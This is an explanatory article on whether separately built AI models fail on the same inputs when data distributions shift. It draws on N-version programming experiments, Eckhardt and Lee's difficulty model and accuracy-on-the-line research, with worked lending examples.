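# Do different AI models fail together when conditions change?

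## What it means for models to fail together

A machine-learning model finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases. Its accuracy usually drops when the new cases no longer resemble the data it learned from. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes it as common in real-world use. For a single model, the main worry is how much accuracy it will lose. When many organisations rely on models from different companies, it also matters whether those models fail on the same cases.

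Suppose three lenders each use an AI model to judge whether loan applicants will repay. Each model comes from a different *vendor*, a company that develops and supplies AI models. The lenders agree that if lender A's model goes offline or its results start to look odd, A will send its applications to B's model, and if necessary to C's. In ordinary times each model misjudges about one applicant in ten, and the models mostly misjudge different applicants. Then a recession starts. Employers that had looked safe for decades close, people with spotless records stop repaying, and all three models get worse. Whether the backup arrangement still helps depends on how often B's model misjudges the same applicants as A's, which the lenders have probably never measured.

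*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes existing gateways and routers that let engineers switch models by changing a single line of code, though the switch often takes weeks of further work when an application already depends on the old model. Switching helps when a model is unavailable, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the replacement also makes.

### How conditions change

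Developers usually test a model on *in-distribution* data, which are examples held back from the same source as the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a good score on these examples guarantees good performance only on more data from that source. Data from a different source is *out-of-distribution*, such as data from an unfamiliar home for a kitchen robot, a new city for a self-driving car, or next year's images for satellite software.

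Each input x (a photo, an email, a loan application) has a right answer y. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes three kinds of shift by which probabilities involving x and y change and which stay the same.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. In the chapter's example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks different from the photographs used in training. The same kind of shift occurs when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

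The mix of cases may change instead. In *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x | y), which describes how each kind of case looks, stays fixed. For instance, diseases may become more or less common while each still causes the same symptoms. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam, then used on mail that is only 10% spam. If the filter makes more mistakes on legitimate mail than on spam, its overall error rate rises even though it would still classify any given message the same way. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a similar change, sub-population shift, in which the data contain the same groups in different proportions.

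Finally, the relation between input and answer may change, so that the same input calls for a different answer. This is *concept shift*, a change in p(y | x). Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right translation of a word can depend on where the speaker lives. When spammers adopt a new strategy, features that used to mark a message as harmless no longer do. For the lenders, twenty years at the same car plant used to predict repayment, but it predicts very little after the plant closes. More training on the old records would not help here, because they reflect the old relation.

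Real shocks rarely involve only one kind of shift. Raschka uses the term *domain shift* for a change in both the inputs and their relation to the answer, and considers it perhaps the hardest to handle. The recession probably combines applicants with unfamiliar work histories, a larger share who will default, and old signs of reliability that no longer predict repayment. Shifts can also be gradual. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a shopping system that keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. It also describes a shift caused by a model's own users, in which a lender starts approving people who wear Oxford shoes because Oxfords were correlated with repayment in its data, and soon every applicant wears them.

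### Four different claims

"The three models failed together" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Failing together may mean only that every model's average accuracy fell. To show this, an analyst needs each model's error rate before and after the change, preferably on common test sets so that the rates are comparable. The claim is easy to check because it takes only one number per model per test set, but those numbers don't show which applicants each model got wrong.

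A stronger claim is that the models show *joint failure*, meaning that two or more of them are wrong on the same input. Averages can't establish this. The analyst has to give every model the same applications, find out the right answer to each one, and count the applications that two or more models misjudged. For loans, some answers will be missing because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The analyst then has to compare the count with the number expected by chance, because any two imperfect models will sometimes be wrong on the same case by luck. If the claim is that the shift made the models miss the same inputs, the analyst also needs the count from before the shift, since the overlap may already have existed.

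A further claim is that the models give the same wrong answer. Testing this requires the answers themselves, on a task with more than two possible answers, because two models that are both wrong when choosing between "will repay" and "will default" always agree. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that are both wrong and pick at random among the wrong options will agree a third of the time. To be evidence of a shared mistake, agreement between wrong answers has to exceed that rate, and in practice a higher one, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

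The last claim is that the systems take the same harmful action. The evidence for it is a record of what each system did, when, and what damage followed. A shared wrong answer isn't enough evidence, because two models may misread a market in the same way and then act differently, with one selling while the other stops and asks a person. Part of the reason is *post-training*, the training that follows a language model's initial text prediction and shapes how it answers and acts. Two models with much the same knowledge can come out of it with different habits. Shared harm can also occur without any error. Each of the three lenders may be right, judging by its own books, to cut lending in a struggling town, but the three cuts together may deepen the town's slump.

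If two models give the same wrong answer, they must both have got the same input wrong. No other claim here guarantees another. Joint failure can even grow while average accuracy stays the same. For example, each lender's model might be wrong about 10% of applicants before and after some change, while the errors shift from different applicants to the same ones. Someone tracking only the error rates would not detect this shift.

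### Two models whose errors triple

Suppose two models, A and B, are each wrong on 10% of inputs before a shift and on 30% after it. How often are both wrong at once?

The natural baseline is *independent failure*, which means that one model's error gives no information about whether the other errs. Joint failure then equals the product of the error rates:

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)

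Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 10% of inputs before the shift and 30% after it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs before the shift and 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, after it. If B is wrong exactly where A is wrong, joint failure rises from 10% to 30%.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Both wrong, if errors are independent | 1% | 9% |
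| Both wrong, if errors coincide fully | 10% | 30% |
| B wrong when A is wrong, if independent | 10% | 30% |
| B wrong when A is wrong, if errors coincide fully | 100% | 100% |

The models' shared drop in accuracy is the same in both scenarios, so that drop alone doesn't show how much their errors overlap. The possible range of joint failure is wider than the table suggests. Out of 1,000 inputs, A's 300 errors and B's 300 errors could fall on entirely separate inputs, making joint failure zero. If all we know is that both error rates rose from 10% to 30%, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

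If two models fail independently and each one's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, their joint failure rate rises ninefold, from 1% to 9%. An analyst who counts 10 shared failures per thousand inputs before a shift and 90 after it has therefore found a serious practical problem, but no sign that the models have become more alike. A count of 150 after the shift would suggest that they have, because independence accounts for only 90 of those failures. *Error correlation* measures how far two models' errors coincide beyond what their error rates imply, on a scale where 0 is independence and 1 is identical errors. When both models have the same error rate, it equals the excess over independence divided by the largest possible excess. For 150 shared failures, that is (150 − 90) / (300 − 90), or about 0.29.

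Models whose errors are independent can still be wrong together on most inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a pathological case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". Suppose two classifiers were each wrong on 10% of pictures before the swap, independently, so both were right on 81%. After the swap, both are wrong on that same 81%. Each now has an error rate of 90%, so the product rule still holds exactly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and the error correlation is zero, but the second classifier is nearly useless as a backup. A concept shift can do this to good models because they learned the old relation between inputs and labels well.

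Joint failure indicates how much damage to expect, but finding out whether the models share a weakness requires error correlation, which compares their failures with what would happen if they failed independently. Software engineers face the same choice of measure when they run several versions of a program for safety. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) judges such redundancy against the benefit that independent failures would bring.

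### Backups, cross-checks and crises

The value of B's model as a backup depends on how often it is wrong when A's model is wrong. If errors are independent, B's model correctly handles nine out of ten of the applicants that A's model gets wrong in normal times and seven out of ten after the shift, which makes it a worse backup but still well worth having. If errors coincide fully, B's model gets all of those applicants wrong too, both before and after the shift. Adding lender C's model when errors are independent greatly reduces the all-wrong rate, the share of inputs on which every model in a group is wrong, to 0.1% before the shift and 2.7% after. It doesn't reduce the rate at all when errors coincide fully.

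Ecologists and other resilience researchers concluded long ago that redundancy protects a system only when the components that do the same job respond differently to a disturbance (summarised in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). Using different vendors does not ensure this, because two vendors may have built their products on the same *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many uses. That would be a case of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term can also cover models that share components or behave alike.

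A backup of this sort works only if somebody notices that A's answer is wrong. Often nobody does, so firms cross-check by putting the same question to two models and sending disagreements to a person. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models into one prediction, for example by a vote. Suppose the two models from the worked example answer yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of inputs before the shift, and an answer they agree on is wrong only about once in 80 cases. After the shift they disagree on 42%, and an agreed answer is wrong about once in six or seven. Agreement is then much weaker evidence that an answer is right, but staff can at least tell from the jump in disagreements that something has changed. If the errors coincide fully, the models never disagree, so the cross-check flags nothing even though the share of wrong answers triples.

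In a crisis, many systems act within the same days or hours, and their errors affect the same people. An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can normally try another, but that won't help if all the lenders' models misjudge the applicant. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misestimate the same risks, misprice loans, and leave some households and businesses without service. The Bank also plans to test for "herding" in markets, where models acting alike could amplify selloffs during periods of stress, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

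These dangers differ from the more familiar one of a supplier outage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, lists dependence on third parties and correlation in markets as separate vulnerabilities, and a lender can have one without the other. If all three lenders rent computing power from one company, a single outage stops them all, however different their models' errors are. Even if they share no suppliers, their models may misjudge the same applicants.

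The two problems also come to light differently. In June 2026, members of a British consortium on AI in finance said that trouble from an outage can spread within minutes, whereas correlated errors may build up gradually across firms and become apparent only when someone compares the firms' results (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Lender A can see its own losses rise in the recession, but it would need B's and C's records to find out whether they are losing money on the same kinds of borrower.

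## Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Even if the lenders' three vendors had never shared code, data or staff, their models would probably misjudge some of the same applicants, because some applicants are hard for anyone to judge. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical programs safer through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one set of written requirements, the *specification*, without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's output. The method helps only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

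### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check simulated radar echoes against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor.

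Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening wouldn't remove faults that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. To judge the overlap between failures, Knight and Leveson needed a *null model*, an account of what independence would look like. Theirs gave each program the same chance of failing on every test, equal to its observed failure rate. The chance that no program fails on a given test is then

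P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one program fails is calculated in the same way, and the remainder is the chance that two or more fail. Over a million tests, two or more programs should fail together about 127 times if failures are independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction; 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

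About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results at a computer's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Differences in the students' backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had traced all involved programs from both universities, and the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

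### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result, objecting that the problem was small, the testing was limited and the development process lacked rigor. They also cited their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

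In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms in detail, which left its programmers less room to differ. A later NASA-led study of twenty programs also rejected the assumption that failures were independent, and its team included one of the critics.

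*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) raises a more technical objection. The anti-missile program joins many of its conditions with a logical OR, so one true condition makes the result true even if the program gets another condition wrong. The mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, which is the same for every program, so hidden mistakes in different programs tend to surface on the same inputs. Bishop calculates that this effect could raise the joint failure rate to ten or a hundred times what it would be if the programs failed independently, so the anti-missile problem may be something of a worst case.

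The tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment is therefore a poor guide to other problems, but the finding that failures were dependent has held up better. The NASA programs, which processed data from aircraft motion sensors, had little scope for this kind of masking. Even so, a majority vote among three of them cut the failure rate only fourfold, on average, compared with a single program. Bishop describes two unrelated faults in the code for detecting broken sensors. Both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed, so programs with different faults failed together.

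A later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures did better, which supports the critics' point about method. A vote among three of its programs failed about thirteen times less often than a single program. Voting had also helped in the 1986 experiment, where groups of three programs failed on about 4 cases in 100,000, compared with 70 for single programs. Careful development can evidently reduce the overlap a great deal, but none of these results justifies assuming that programs fail independently.

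### Why varying difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why we should expect programs written by isolated teams to fail together. They imagine the population of programs that teams might write to a specification. Let the *item difficulty* d(x) be the share of that population that fails on input x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability p = E[d], the average difficulty over the inputs that arise in use.

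Now pick two programs separately. For a particular input x, knowing whether the first fails reveals nothing about the second, so both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over inputs gives E[d²]. Because the variance of d is E[d²] − (E[d])², this can be written as

P(both fail) = E[d²] = p² + Var(d)

The p² term comes from the product rule in the previous section. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. So whenever difficulty varies, programs from completely isolated teams will on average fail together more often than the product rule predicts, because one program's failure on an unknown input is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

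Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random and then both coins are tossed, each shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

Knight and Leveson's test could reject independence even if their students had shared no habits or reference books. The test's null model treats all inputs as equally difficult, so the test can't distinguish shared habits from some inputs being harder than others.

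Majority voting can be much less effective when some inputs are harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When difficulty varies, it takes seventeen programs. On inputs where more than half the population fails, adding programs makes it more likely that the correct ones are outvoted.

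### A shift toward hard inputs

The joint failure rate depends on how difficult each input is and on how often each input occurs. A covariate shift can change the second without touching the first. Suppose that 90% of the lenders' applicants are easy to judge, with d = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with d = 0.5. A randomly chosen model then has an error rate of

p = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068

and two separately built models are both wrong with probability

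E[d²] = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

A recession raises the share of hard applicants to 40%, but each kind of applicant is as difficult to assess as before. The same calculation now gives an error rate of 0.212 and a joint failure rate of 0.100.

| | 10% hard applicants | 40% hard applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 6.8% | 21.2% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 0.5% | 4.5% |
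| Both wrong, with varying difficulty | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| B wrong when A is wrong | 37% | 47% |
| Error correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Joint failure has risen fourfold, but the error correlation, here Var(d) / (p(1 − p)), has hardly moved, so a regulator who watched only the correlation would miss the change. The ratio of joint failure to the rate expected if the models failed independently would be even more misleading, because it falls from about 5.5 to 2.2, which wrongly suggests that the models have become less alike. If every applicant became hard, the correlation would drop to zero even though both models would be wrong together on a quarter of all cases.

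Nearly all the joint failures in this example, before and after the recession, involve hard applicants. B's model corrects 98% of A's mistakes on easy applicants but only half of those on hard ones. If the lenders could recognise the hard cases in advance, sending them to a person would probably help more than adding a third model with the same difficulties.

### Versions that find different inputs hard

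Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens when teams deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are unusually hard for method A tend to be unusually easy for method B. Joint failures are then less common than they would be if failures were independent. Having different difficulty functions isn't enough to make the covariance negative. If every input were exactly half as difficult for B as for A, the functions would differ everywhere and the covariance would still be positive. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*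 (2023), which applies the theory to image classifiers, overlooks this when it infers negative correlation from different difficulty functions alone.

Suppose lender A's model relies on employment records and lender B's on bank transactions. A's model gets half of self-employed applicants wrong, and B's gets half of new bank customers wrong. Each group makes up 10% of applicants, with no overlap. Each model gets 2% of all other applicants wrong, including those in the other model's high-error group. Each model still has an overall error rate of 6.8%, but both are wrong on only 0.23% of applicants, about half the rate expected if their errors were independent and a tenth of the rate in the earlier example.

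If the share of self-employed applicants then rises to 40%, replacing applicants who are easy for both models to assess, A's error rate rises to 21.2%. Joint failure stays near 0.5%, so B's model remains an excellent backup. But if the recession brought in a new group whom each model misjudged half the time, and that group made up 40% of applicants, joint failure would be at least 10% and B's model would no longer be an excellent backup.

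Engineers have rarely been able to show that the failures of separately built systems are negatively correlated. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They report a positive correlation in the 1986 data and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Bishop found negative dependence between some individual faults in two reactor-protection programs. One program's errors always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0, so they could never be wrong together. The same would be true of two lending models if one made only wrong approvals and the other only wrong refusals.

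Using different methods can reduce joint failure even when the covariance stays positive, but it has drawbacks. The method that differs most may also be less accurate, and the added diversity may not make up for that. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although certification didn't rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping versions separate would have limited communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

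AI has made it easy to produce the separate versions needed to repeat the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the screening. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

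One geometric mistake caused most of the failures. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group failed 419 times, so voting protected against isolated faults much better than shared ones.

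*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports a broader test, covering 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. Asking the models for unconventional solutions hardly helped.

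Failures in the study also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. The average score for excess overlap was 3.39 on edge cases and 2.04 on ordinary tests. Most of that difference is probably because the score grows with the square root of the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. After adjusting for this, the correlation is roughly 0.7 on ordinary tests and a little under 0.8 on edge cases. This is weak evidence that unusual inputs make programs more alike, but the correlation is high even on ordinary tests.

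### From written programs to trained models

Eckhardt and Lee's derivation applies to any population of models whose answers are right or wrong, however they are built. Machine learning makes some of its quantities easier to measure. A developer can train many models and count how many miss each input, whereas software engineers seldom had enough versions to do so. Joint failures are also common enough to count when error rates are several percent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the very low error rates such software requires. But developers can't use counts from before a shift to determine how difficult unfamiliar inputs will be.

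Trained models have no close equivalent of a software specification. Knight and Leveson's students worked from a document meant to define the correct output for every input, whereas a trained model learns from examples, which may not determine the correct output for inputs unlike them. Software projects had a milder version of this problem when their specifications contained gaps. In one reactor-protection experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the teams' own mistakes. If vendors all test their models on data with the same gaps, the remaining faults may likewise be shared.

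Eckhardt and Lee also treat the right answer to each input as fixed. A concept shift changes that answer, so most models may be wrong on inputs they used to get right. When that happens, adding models to a vote makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

The assumption that each version is a separate draw fits AI vendors least well. Vendors can copy one another's methods, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the possible reasons their programs failed together. Such links can add to the joint failures that difficult inputs already cause. In the lending example, copying could raise the joint failure rate before the recession from 2.5% to as much as 6.8%.

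These two causes are hard to separate in practice because difficulty depends on who builds the systems as well as on the input. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a different development process would produce a different d(x). A question may be "hard" for today's language models because they all learned from text that contains wrong answers to it. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether difficulty explains how often those models make the same mistakes.

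## Accuracy before and after a shift falls on one line

If some inputs are hard for almost every model, a shift toward those inputs should lower every model's accuracy, and models of similar quality should lose similar amounts. Many image classifiers follow this pattern so closely that an analyst can predict a model's accuracy after a shift from its accuracy before, without knowing how the model works. Researchers call this *accuracy-on-the-line*. The pattern concerns average accuracy, so showing that the models are wrong on the same images requires further evidence.

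### Rebuilding two famous test sets

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of competition had led researchers to fit their models to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories. The team gathered new images from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran existing models on the new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

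Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. These gains are evidence that researchers had not merely fitted their models to the old images, because later models should then have gained little on the new ones.

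Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To build the ImageNet set, they asked online workers to pick out the photos that showed a given object. On a test set made from the photos that workers picked most often, the models' average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. On the main new set, which matched the original's selection rates, it was 12 points lower, although the labels in both sets were correct. People scored about the same on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, so the new ones seem to be harder only for the models.

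### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested how widely the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, measured accuracy on test images from both, and plotted each model as a point. The table gives the R² of each fitted line, the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that the line accounts for.

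| Training data | Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
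| Wildlife photos | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

As with a product in use, the models in the satellite test were trained on older images, from 2002 to 2013, and tested on newer ones, from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues scored them in whichever part of the world they did worst. On the wildlife photos, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photos, and the second group fitted its line rather poorly. Under some other shifts, the models' accuracies before and after don't fall on a line at all.

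Where models fall on one line, most of a developer's choices only move a model along it. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied the models' size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on as little as 1% of it. Smaller datasets and shorter training made models less accurate on both test sets but left them on the same line, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. Changing the architecture didn't move models off the line either. Two vendors who train different kinds of network on the same data should therefore expect about the same loss of accuracy after a shift, provided the networks were equally accurate before it.

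### From accuracy before to accuracy after

A straight line on ordinary percentages can't hold everywhere, because accuracy has to stay between 0% and 100%. The raw line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 would give a model with 40% accuracy on the old images a score of −5% on the new ones. Miller and colleagues therefore use the *probit* scale, which stretches out the two ends. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the line is

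Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a slope a of 0.946 and an intercept b of −0.309. The most accurate model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9% on the original images. To predict its new score:

1. Convert the old accuracy: Φ⁻¹(0.829) = 0.95.
2. Apply the line: 0.946 × 0.95 − 0.309 = 0.59.
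3. Convert back: Φ(0.59) = 0.722, or 72.2%.

The model's measured accuracy on the new images was also 72.2%. AlexNet, a much older network, scored 56.5% on the original images. The same calculation gives 43.9% for AlexNet on the new images, and its measured accuracy was 44.0%.

Better models on this line lose fewer percentage points, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. If the line continued that far, a model with 98% accuracy before the shift would drop to about 95%, so its error rate would be about 2.5 times as high.

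### From averages to individual images

Varying item difficulty, the explanation that Eckhardt and Lee gave for joint failures in software, can also produce a line. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

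accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

In a model from Recht and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is its skill minus one constant, divided by a second constant. A new test set changes the constants but not the skill, so when each classifier's new accuracy is plotted against its old one on this scale, all the points fall on the same straight line. They offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

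The sketch also shows why a line can't prove that errors overlap. Suppose two equally skilled classifiers both drop from 80% to 70% accuracy, and σ is the same before and after the shift.

| | All images equally hard (σ = 0) | Difficulty varies (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each classifier's accuracy | 80% → 70% | 80% → 70% |
| Both wrong | 4% → 9% | 8.7% → 15.7% |

The errors are independent in the first column and overlap a good deal in the second, but a plot of the accuracies would show the same line for both, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −0.32.

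*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) argues that the line follows from overlapping errors. If two classifiers with accuracies μ₁ and μ₂ made independent errors, they would be both right or both wrong on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of images. For ImageNet classifiers, the measured share is about 25 percentage points higher.

The weaker of two classifiers is seldom right where the stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. If two classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, the weaker one would be right where the stronger one was wrong on 14% of images, and both would be wrong on 6%. If the first figure is 5% instead, both are wrong on 15%.

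In the ideal case, the weaker classifier is never right where the stronger one is wrong. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three get the same 60% of images right, the better two also get another 10% right, and only the best gets a further 10% right. The gaps between the accuracies are the sizes of those last two groups. If a shift makes both groups grow by a fifth, each gap grows from 10 to 12 percentage points, and the accuracies might become 45%, 57% and 69%. Plotted against the original accuracies, these fall on a straight line.

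That argument fails if the shift changes the two groups very differently. In an example from Mania and Sra, one group grows to 40% of images while the other vanishes, so the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle classifier ends up 20 points above the line through the other two. They therefore assume that, for any three classifiers, the share of images with each pattern of right and wrong answers (only the best is right, only the weakest is wrong, and so on) changes only within set limits. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, no such share fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38%, give or take less than one percentage point. If changes stay within that range, the 70% classifier in the ideal case can be at most 5.5 points off the line. With independent errors, a shift of the same size could put it 16 points off.

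The condition does not cover images that all three models get right or all three get wrong. If 20% of images moved from the first group to the second, the accuracies would fall from 60%, 70% and 80% to 40%, 50% and 60%. They would still fall on a straight line, but the all-wrong rate would double. So the all-wrong rate, which matters most for backups, can change a lot while the accuracies stay on a line.

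Mania and Sra don't know whether lines also arise in practice when their conditions fail. But they have direct evidence that ImageNet classifiers miss many of the same images, because they compared the classifiers' answers image by image. They used the original test set, so the overlap existed before the shift.

### When agreement follows the same line

Baek and colleagues measured *agreement* between pairs of models, the share of inputs on which both give the same answer. An analyst can calculate it without knowing the right answers. Across more than 20 shifts and hundreds of neural networks, agreement before and after the shift fell on a line whenever accuracy did, usually with almost the same slope and intercept. When accuracy didn't fall on a clear line, neither did agreement. Random forests and other older methods followed the accuracy line, but their agreement didn't match it.

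An analyst can therefore estimate accuracy after a shift from unlabelled data, by fitting the line to the models' agreement and applying it to their accuracies from before the shift. On most of the shifts where a line fit well, a refined version of this method was off by about two percentage points or less, but on CIFAR-10.2 it was off by nearly four.

Agreement also sets a minimum for joint failure. Whenever exactly one of two models is wrong, the two must disagree. So if each model has error rate e and they disagree on a share D of inputs,

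P(both wrong) ≥ e − D/2

Suppose two ImageNet classifiers are each 80% accurate and agree on 80% of images. On the lines that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, these figures correspond to about 69% accuracy and 71% agreement after the shift. Both classifiers must then be wrong on at least 10% of images before the shift and 17% after it, compared with 4% and 10% if their errors were independent. These are only minimums, so they don't show whether the errors coincide more after the shift. But disagreement rises from 20% to 29%, which wouldn't happen if the shift led both classifiers to the same wrong answers.

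The networks in that study had trained separately and for a long time. Developers now often start from a foundation model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on their own task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether several fine-tuned copies of one model still differ enough for the pattern to appear. Each experiment varied only the order of the training examples, which tenth of the data each copy saw, or the random starting values of the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer.

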